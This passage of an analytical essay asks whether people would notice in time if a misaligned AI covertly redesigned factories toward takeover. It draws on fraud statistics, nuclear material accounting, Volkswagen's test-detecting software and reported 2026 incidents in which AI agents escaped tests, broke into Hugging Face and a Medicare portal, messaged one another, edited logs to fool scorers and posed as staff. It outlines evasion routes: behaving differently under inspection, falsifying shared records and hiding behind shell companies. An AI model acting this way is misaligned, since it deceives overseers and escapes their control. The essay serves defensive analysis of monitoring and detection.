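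Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. External auditors first detected only about 2% or 3%. More than half the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. If an AI ran the accounts department, there would still be customers and suppliers, but fewer employees to notice a strange invoice.

People with more authority got away with fraud for longer. The median fraud lasted 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Fraud in a company's published accounts lasted 24 months. An AI that orders the goods, records their arrival and approves the payment has more control than most managers, so the longer figures are probably a better guide to how long it could deceive people.

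The frauds lasted a median of 12 months whether one person, two people or a larger group took part, although groups stole much more. Accomplices share the money and have a reason to keep quiet, which may be why frauds involving more people didn't end sooner. Most people working on an AI's redesign would gain nothing from keeping quiet, and they might not know there was anything to hide.

An AI would also lack some of the habits that give fraudsters away. According to ACFE, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign. ACFE lists refusing to take holidays and being unusually close to a supplier among the signs that go with large losses. A dishonest bookkeeper avoids holidays partly because a colleague covering the work might find something odd, but an AI never needs anyone to cover for it. On the other hand, investigators can run a copy of an AI on invented accounts to see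 what it does.

Like the list of secret nuclear sites, the ACFE figures leave out undetected cases, so the true median could be much longer than 12 months. They also describe people taking money or property from an organisation, which leaves somebody worse off. If an AI bought useful machines at a fair price, the owner might see no loss to investigate.

### Measuring what goes in and what comes out

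Nuclear inspectors check quantities of material as well as documents. At each plant, the IAEA calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant handles only things that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be zero. A plant that handles powder or liquid will almost never get exactly zero, because every measurement is slightly wrong and some material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects a typical error for the whole balance of 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plant that makes plutonium fuel, and 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel.

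The same calculation can be done for steel or solvent in a factory. Suppose a factory handles 100,000 tonnes a year and its balance has a standard deviation (the typical size of a random error) of 0.5%, or 500 tonnes. To avoid false alarms, investigators might act only if more than three standard deviations, or 1,500 tonnes, appeared to be missing. A plant with nothing missing would exceed that threshold about once in 700 balances. But a diversion of less than 1,500 tonnes would be hard to establish, and even one of exactly 1,500 tonnes would trigger the alarm only half the time, because random error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. If a robot contains 50 kilograms of metal, 1,500 tonnes is enough for 30,000 robots.

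The IAEA once used a slightly different rule, which the physicist Edwin Lyman explains in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). It accepted a 5% false alarm rate and calculated how large a diversion had to be for inspectors to detect it 95% of the time. The answer is 3.29 standard deviations, or 1,645 tonnes at this factory. An alarm set at 1.645 standard deviations goes off 5% of the time when nothing has been diverted, and a loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold for inspectors to detect it 95% of the time.

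If measurement errors are random, taking a little each year would delay detection but not prevent it. Suppose an AI diverted 500 tonnes a year, and the random error in each year's records had a standard deviation of 500 tonnes. After *n* years, the missing total would be 500*n* tonnes, but the standard deviation of the total error would be only about 500√*n*, because errors in some years cancel errors in others. The missing total would therefore reach three standard deviations after nine years, when √*n* = 3. But a scale that always reads 0.5% low makes the same error every year, so its errors add up instead of cancelling, and an AI that maintains the scale may also decide when it needs adjusting.

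The method works much better for parts that can be counted. If the factory should have 60,000 gearboxes in its store and an inspector finds 59,000, measurement error can't explain the difference. Scrap is the least reliable entry in the records. The IAEA expects an error of 4% when measuring stored scrap and 25% for waste. Lyman found that instruments at Tokai, a Japanese nuclear site, could measure contaminated plutonium scrap only to within 10% to 50%. Ordinary metal scrap is easier to weigh, but it's still hard to tell how many gearboxes went into a heap of broken machinery.

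Nuclear inspectors have sometimes been unable to resolve a gap between recorded and measured material for years. By 1994, about 69 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, more than eight times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The operator had found that dust was collecting inside the equipment, but instruments couldn't measure it accurately enough to rule out a diversion. The operator initially refused to cut the equipment open, but agreed to clean out the plant after a campaign group made the dispute public. By November 1996, it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kilograms at a cost of $100 million.

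At Thorp, a nuclear reprocessing plant in Britain, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium for about eight months before anyone noticed. The first warning came from the plant's material accounts, not its safety instruments, so the accounts worked, though slowly. The plant is not known to have lost material to theft. A large gap in the accounts usually has an innocent cause, and proving it can mean stopping production, so managers have good reason to wait before investigating.

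The IAEA has limited power to insist on faster answers. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, its advisers proposed numerical goals in 1977 for how quickly and reliably the agency should detect a diversion, but the agency accepted them as provisional guidelines rather than requirements. An ordinary factory has no such guidelines, and its owner decides how often to check the stock.

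### Volkswagen's test software

From about 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The pollution controls worked fully during the tests but less well on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including roughly half a million in the US. American regulators later found that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

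The regulators had accurate measurements from real cars as well as Volkswagen's paperwork. The tests still failed because the cars behaved differently during them. An AI that controls a plant's machines might likewise run them differently during an inspection, and the inspector could then accurately report what happened that day without describing how the plant normally runs.

Researchers exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment. The group hoped to show European governments that diesel cars could meet the stricter American limits, and wasn't looking for fraud. One of the two Volkswagens exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35, and the other by a factor of 5 to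 20. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it.

The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's regulator tested them again and found emissions were still too high. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told Californian officials about the software, against instructions from superiors. The company formally admitted it in September, after regulators threatened not to approve its next year's models. The admission came 16 months after good measurements were published, even though regulators could buy a car and test it whenever they liked.

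Volkswagen's deception was easier to carry out than a factory redesign because it was almost entirely software and needed no new buildings or suppliers. It was harder to hide, though, because millions of the cars were on public roads, where outsiders could test them, whereas a single converted plant is fenced off from outsiders.

### Germany's Mefo bills

In the 1930s the German government hid much of the cost of rearming. Hjalmar Schacht, the president of the central bank, arranged for several big industrial firms to set up a company called the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft ("metallurgical research company"), or Mefo. The company had a capital of one million Reichsmarks and did no research.

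Arms manufacturers sent their bills to Mefo instead of the government. Mefo accepted each bill, promising to pay it later, and the manufacturer could exchange it for cash because the central bank had agreed to take it. The state guaranteed the payment, but the debt didn't appear in its published budget. By 1938, Mefo bills worth about 12 billion Reichsmarks were in circulation or at the central bank. That was 12,000 times Mefo's capital and more than a tenth of Germany's yearly national income.

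An auditor at one of the manufacturers would have found a genuine order, delivery and payment, but a misleading customer name. Foreign governments could see that Germany was rearming, and Hitler openly announced conscription in 1935, but they could not work out from the published accounts how much the government had borrowed to rearm. In the terms used for an AI's redesign, the activity became visible, but its finances and the party responsible for the debt stayed hidden.

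The Mefo scheme is only a partial guide to what an AI could do. A dictatorship ran it with the central bank's help, and manufacturers who asked questions risked losing their contracts or worse. An AI would not have a central bank willing to exchange its IOUs for cash. But the scheme didn't require the manufacturers' bookkeepers to falsify anything, and an AI would benefit from the same arrangement, because a supplier could keep honest books while misunderstanding who its customer was.

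### Data centres under unfamiliar names

Businesses still use shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, for lawful purposes. American technology firms often buy land for data centres through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. The firms may want to stop landowners from raising their prices or competitors from learning about their plans.

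In 2018, officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a company called Sharka LLC and declined to say who was behind it. About two months later, the city revealed that Google was. Meta used the name Laidley LLC while planning its huge data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, and announced its role in December 2024.

These arrangements hid the owner's identity from residents, but they did not hide the building itself. Some officials knew who the owner was, and the electricity company had to know how much power the site would need. Residents learned Google's name only after the city had approved the project, when it was harder to object. A misaligned AI could benefit from the same delay without doing anything unusual. Honest companies use shell companies so often that finding one would barely change the odds that a project had a hidden purpose.

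Ownership registers help when the hidden party is a person. Britain, for example, requires companies to name the people who control them. An AI that drafts everything a director signs is not one of those people, so an investigator could read a legally correct entry and still not learn that the AI was making the decisions.

### When one system supplies every record

Volkswagen and the German government could falsify or disguise some records but had little control over others. An AI that handles a company's paperwork might supply nearly all of its records. At the drum-filling plant, it could write the planning application, file the tax return, update the stock list and prepare the maintenance report that the insurer reads, so four outside organisations would hold documents from the same source.

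Karnofsky calls it "fakery" when AIs hide their headquarters on a company's servers while seeming to work for the company. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that AIs might in principle keep people indefinitely inside a "Potemkin village", a false front that hides what is really happening. He also describes a "rogue deployment", in which AIs do so much of an AI company's programming so fast that they can use its computers without supervision. He thinks staff might then be wrong even about which programs had run.

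Both were speculating about future AIs, and mostly about what happens inside computers. Keeping up a false picture of a factory would be harder, because people and other companies come into contact with the real one. A supplier keeps its own copy of an invoice, and a false temperature reading won't stop a tank from overheating. If the records list 40 robots and the plant has 400, anyone who walks through it can see the error. But somebody has to compare the AI's records with this other evidence, and companies adopt automatic record-keeping largely to spare people that kind of work.

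The earlier formula for the chance that at least one of *n* observers notices a change assumed that they were independent. Suppose instead that with probability *c* a single failure, such as a false stock list that they all rely on, blinds every observer at once. Otherwise they are independent, and each has a chance *p* of noticing. The chance of detection is then

(1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*].

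The table shows what this does to the earlier examples, in which each observer had a 20% chance of noticing.

| Chance that one failure blinds everyone (*c*) | One site (8 observers) | Ten sites (80 observers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 42% | 50% |
| 90% | 8% | 10% |

The chance of detection can't exceed 1 − *c*, however many observers there are. At a site with eight observers and *c* at 50%, doubling the number of observers raises the chance of detection from 42% to only 49%. Halving *c* instead raises it to 62%. Adding an inspector who counts the stock therefore helps much more than adding a ninth office that reads the same stock list.

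Nobody has measured *c* for a company where an AI keeps the records. It would depend on how many of the observers rely on those records, and on whether the AI was able and willing to falsify them consistently. It would also be lower for some questions than others. An AI could hardly convince everyone that a large plant didn't exist, but if it proposed the official reason for building the plant, every office would probably have that same reason on file.

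### Making the checks independent again

Investigators could add checks that don't pass through the AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" ways for countries to check one another's use of AI chips, each meant to provide meaningful evidence even if the others fail. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

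Their proposal is for large data centres, and they say that many of the technical devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. A factory already has some independent instruments. The electricity company reads its own meter, and a lorry may cross a public weighbridge.

Even a few independent checks can make a large difference. Suppose six of the eight observers rely on the AI's records, with a 90% chance that a single failure blinds them all. The other two are the electricity company and a worker who can see the production line. If each observer still has a 20% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of the eight does so is

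1 − 0.8² × [1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.8⁶)] ≈ 41%.

If all eight relied on the AI's records, it would be 8%.

The IAEA already has detailed methods for keeping its instruments independent. It seals containers and equipment, uses cameras to record what happens between inspectors' visits, and uses cryptography to check that data came from the right instrument. If someone compromises a security-critical part of an instrument, the agency can't use that instrument's readings as independent evidence. A broken seal doesn't prove that material is missing, so inspectors may have to measure the material again.

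Cryptography protects a reading only after the instrument has made it. It wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the exhaust itself was cleaner during the test. Inspectors at a factory would also need to choose when and where to measure, preferably without telling the AI in advance.

Surprise visits are one way to check a plant without relying on the AI's records. Suppose evidence of a secret redesign is visible on 30 days of the year, and the AI hides it whenever it expects an inspector. Scheduled visits would find nothing. Four surprise visits on random days would have about a 29% chance of including at least one of those 30 days, and twelve would have about a 64% chance. Surprise visits are most useful for checking things that take a long time to move, such as machine tools. They are less useful for checking control programs, which an AI could change within seconds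 of an inspector reaching the gate.

In the ACFE data, frauds at organisations that carried out surprise audits were roughly half as costly and lasted about half as long. Some of that difference may have other causes, because organisations that carry out surprise audits are probably careful in other ways too. The comparison also includes only organisations where somebody found a fraud. But surprise audits are cheap compared with most of the devices that Baker and colleagues describe, and they need no new technology.

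An AI from a different developer could check far more records than people can. It could read every invoice instead of a sample and compare each one with the supplier's copy, which would remove the risk that a sample misses the suspicious items. But it could still see the right document and fail to recognise what is wrong with it, which the PCAOB treats as a separate problem. If the records were accurate and only the purpose of the purchases was hidden, the checking AI would have to judge whether the purchases made sense for the business, as a good human engineer might.

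A second AI may also not be independent of the first. It may have learned from much the same data and overlook the same things, or the auditor may have bought, under a different name, the same model that the company uses.

Companies could test for shared blind spots by planting false entries in the records and seeing which ones each system misses. If each misses 10% and their mistakes are independent, both should miss the same entry about 1% of the time. If 6% of the entries get past both, the second system catches only 40% of the entries the first one misses, rather than 90%. The test has to use false entries that somebody has thought of, so it would give a better estimate for familiar kinds of fraud than for a hidden redesign.

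## Whether notice would come early enough to act on

If an auditor or a second AI found something wrong at a plant, people would still have to understand the problem and act while they could still stop the AI. Karnofsky guesses that people would see some warning signs of an AI takeover, but doubts that this would be enough to prevent one. He points out that civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, but people go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. AIs that had been behaving well might do the same.

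One reader replied that people could unite just as quickly. A takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, whereas the sides in a civil war want different things. But the reader didn't consider this a strong objection, because humanity has often failed to work together on global problems.

The opposite view is that people might need to expose only a small part of the project. Turchin expected people to attack once they saw half-built infrastructure, while the AI still needed them to keep the electricity on. If a redesign covered 100 plants, each with an independent 2% chance of exposure in a year, the chance of at least one being exposed that year would be about 87%. If investigators then traced that plant's design to a particular AI model, its developer could stop running the model for every customer. The other 99 plants would lose the AI that was planning their redesign before anyone had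 found them. This would work only while the AI still ran on computers that its developer controlled.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would react so firmly. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever tried to escape. AIs have since tried to escape in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the reaction as "a collective shrug." They suggest this was partly because the signs appeared in the least worrying way possible. In 2026, AIs broke into the systems of real organisations, which was harder to ignore.

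### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

The AIs involved were agents, systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. Everything they did was digital, and nobody has connected any of it with a factory. But the companies kept detailed logs, so it is possible to see how long people took to notice, identify who was responsible and respond.

The best-documented case is an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's agents carried it out, and according to the company's technical report, the first signs appeared two months earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another. An internal team saw some of this, and also saw that the agents had internet access they should not have had. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a test of the agents' hacking skills but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after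 an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July and had told law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. OpenAI's staff found OpenAI's connection to the attack on 20 July, after a separate alert.

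Hugging Face could stop the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, because an intruder in its servers was obviously unwelcome. A factory owner whose AI has ordered useful machines sees no such intrusion to stop. If the redesign had a hidden purpose, the owner would probably have to find out what was behind it before responding.

After OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had got into three organisations' systems. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April, the start of the review to 23 July and the discovery of all three incidents to 24 July at the latest. Anthropic's records had therefore held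 evidence of the earliest incident for at least 12 weeks, and staff found all three within about two days of starting to look. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

OpenAI's review also found that on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending had accessed non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government later gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the responsible agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September.

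OpenAI learned of the break-in within 54 days, then took at least 29 more to tell the agency. The agency closed the portal five days later, 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government also wants to know why its own systems missed the breach.

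In a later case, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of the agents began probing Epoch AI's live website, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article that relies on an earlier press report. Epoch AI noticed the activity. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one.

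| Case | Act | Who noticed first, and when | Disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Anthropic in at least two of three cases, 23–24 July | To the organisations 27 July, to the public 30 July | Anthropic suspended cyber tests on 23 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | To the agency 10 September, to the public 24 September | The agency closed the portal on 15 September |
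| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, during the attack | By Hugging Face 16 July, by OpenAI 21 July | OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and stopped training the model on 25 July |
| Gemini agents at Epoch AI | 20 October | Epoch AI, during the activity | In the press 16 November | Researchers moved the test to a copy of the site |

A larger count gives similar delays. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against such incidents, listed 59 of them between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first act to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Like the ACFE fraud figures, the list leaves out cases that nobody found.

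### One exposure and the next

These incidents somewhat support the view that partial exposure can be enough. The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic and OpenAI to review their old records, and those reviews uncovered the three Anthropic breaches and the Medicare breach. Similarly, if an engineer found an undisclosed control at one plant, the owners of other plants designed by the same AI would have a reason to check for similar controls.

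To act on a warning, outsiders would first have to know which AI was involved. Manifold's list gives the exact model and version for only 12% of its incidents, so outsiders often couldn't have checked for the same behaviour elsewhere. After Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board, volunteers searching the open web traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the volunteers could read the messages on most of the new sites but couldn't tell which company's agents had written them. Much of the activity also lacked independent confirmation.

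The volunteers searched for odd names and phrases that the agents kept reusing, which an AI trying to hide would presumably avoid. Most agents in the 2026 incidents were not trying to hide from people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study of the Hugging Face attack, reports that many agents were interested in altering records of their actions, but that in the cases the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool an automated scorer. Among the exceptions, an agent in a British government test used fake identities, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026), and the agents at Epoch AI posed as its staff. People still took weeks or months to discover some agents that had made little effort to hide from them, so an AI that did try to hide would probably go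 unnoticed for longer than the delays in the table.

### The turbines in Memphis

Physical equipment is easier for outsiders to see, but seeing it early doesn't guarantee an early response. For example, xAI began training models at its Colossus data centre in Memphis in July 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power it wanted, and brought in portable gas turbines to make up the difference. The Federation of American Scientists later studied the turbines in aerial photographs.

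Outsiders noticed the turbines almost at once. In late August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, asked the county health department to act on at least 18 turbines that xAI was operating without an air pollution permit. The department initially said that portable turbines did not need a permit from it if they stayed in one place for less than a year. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

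That spring, the charity's aerial photographs showed 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were running, and ordinary photographs couldn't show whether he was right. In April the charity published thermal images showing 33 turbines giving off heat. In July 2025, about a year after xAI started training, the health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. By then the site was getting more of its power from the grid, and xAI had begun removing some of the others.

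The first warning came within about two months, but people needed another eight to establish how many turbines were running and about three more to get a decision. Meanwhile, the number on site had nearly doubled. xAI was not hiding who owned the turbines or what they were for, and local residents who objected to the pollution had a strong reason to pursue the matter. A factory with quiet machines and a respectable owner might not attract complaints like these.

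### Growth during a delay

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the hidden activity grows. If the activity doubles every *d* months, then during a detection lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

During a lag of 18 months, something that doubles every year grows to about 2.8 times its original size, while something that doubles every month grows to about 260,000 times. The table gives the growth for three lags: the 70-day median from Manifold's list, 18 months, and the 28 months that American capital spending figures took to appear.

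| Doubling time | 70 days | 18 months | 28 months | Basis for the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 1.02 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | Recent production of robotic arms |
| 1 year | 1.1 times | 2.8 times | 5 times | Models of an economy run by robots |
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 8 times | 25 times | Recent production of humanoid robots |
| 1 month | 5 times | 260,000 times | 270 million times | Conjecture |

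The first rate is the best supported, because robotic arms are an established industry. The six-month rate is also a measured trend, but it may not last. Yearly doubling is only a forecast by Binder and Forethought.

No known industry supports monthly doubling at a large scale. If the 3,000 robots in the earlier factory example doubled every month for 18 months, there would be nearly 800 million of them. Gearbox factories could not make nearly enough gearboxes for that many robots. Growth at this rate would require something like the cell-sized machines that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which nobody has built.

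A lag is dangerous if it lasts longer than the AI needs to become too strong to stop. Suppose that *N* is the size at which the project first leaves a trace that someone could notice, and *X* is the size at which people could no longer stop it. The project takes *d* × log₂(*X*/*N*) to grow from one to the other, so the time left when the news arrives is

*d* × log₂(*X*/*N*) − *L*.

Nobody knows how many robots *X* would be. If the project became noticeable at 3,000 robots and unstoppable at a million, the number of robots would have to double about 8.4 times between those points. With an 18-month lag, people would have nearly seven years left to act if the number doubled yearly, and about 2.7 years if it doubled every six months. If it doubled monthly, they would find out almost ten months too late. Even with a nine-month lag, they would be about three weeks late.

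At the growth rates that have some evidence behind them, a delay of a year or two would be a serious setback but would probably leave time to act. A much smaller *X* would leave much less time. An AI that needed only 10,000 robots would need fewer than two doublings, and with yearly doubling people would have about three months left. An AI that could win control through hacking or a weapon might not need robots at all, in which case people couldn't tell from the size of its factories how long they had.

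The formula also assumes that the project reinvests its output. A single converted plant that doesn't would stay the same size during the lag. But people may come to depend on it, as one of Turchin's readers imagined, which would make it harder to close.

### The pauses of 2026

Once OpenAI and Anthropic had traced the break-ins to their own models, both acted within days. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and reported three days later that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model that had done most of the damage, along with models derived from it. Anthropic suspended all its cyber tests the day it found signs of internet access. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, also records a temporary halt in training.

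By pausing, both companies gave up research time in a competitive industry, and Anthropic disclosed breaches that two of the victims had not noticed. The pauses are evidence that developers will stop a misbehaving AI when the proof is in their own logs and they can stop it themselves.

They are weaker evidence about a factory. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no customers lost a service when it stopped. Closing the 12,000-worker plant in the earlier example would cost about $2.3 million a day in wages alone. Its owner would also have to shut down a working plant on the suspicion that the AI that designed it had another purpose. Even with thermal images of particular machines and a specific pollution rule to apply, officials in Memphis let 15 turbines keep running.

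OpenAI also had chances to stop before the pauses. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, its staff linked suspicious activity to the test. At the time of the July repairs, incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The July repairs fixed a known fault but left the agents with the same reasons to look for another. Someone who finds an undisclosed remote connection at a plant could make the same mistake by removing the connection but letting the AI keep designing plants.

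Early signs also tend to look minor. Australian officials initially rated the Medicare breach as low in impact, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after OpenAI's email. Even after the announcement, the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That seems a fair description of the damage, since there was no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. But a rating based on damage is a poor guide to what the same AI might do elsewhere, and it would miss a hidden control at a working factory that had not yet done any damage.

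Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and the report on the German wiki, told Axios that he and his colleagues had not expected such serious misbehaviour this early. The systems that misbehaved could not run a factory, so governments and companies have some time to decide how they would respond to a more capable one. For example, a company could agree in advance to suspend an AI's design work whenever inspectors found the same undisclosed control at two of its plants. Managers could then stop the work without first proving what the AI's goals were.
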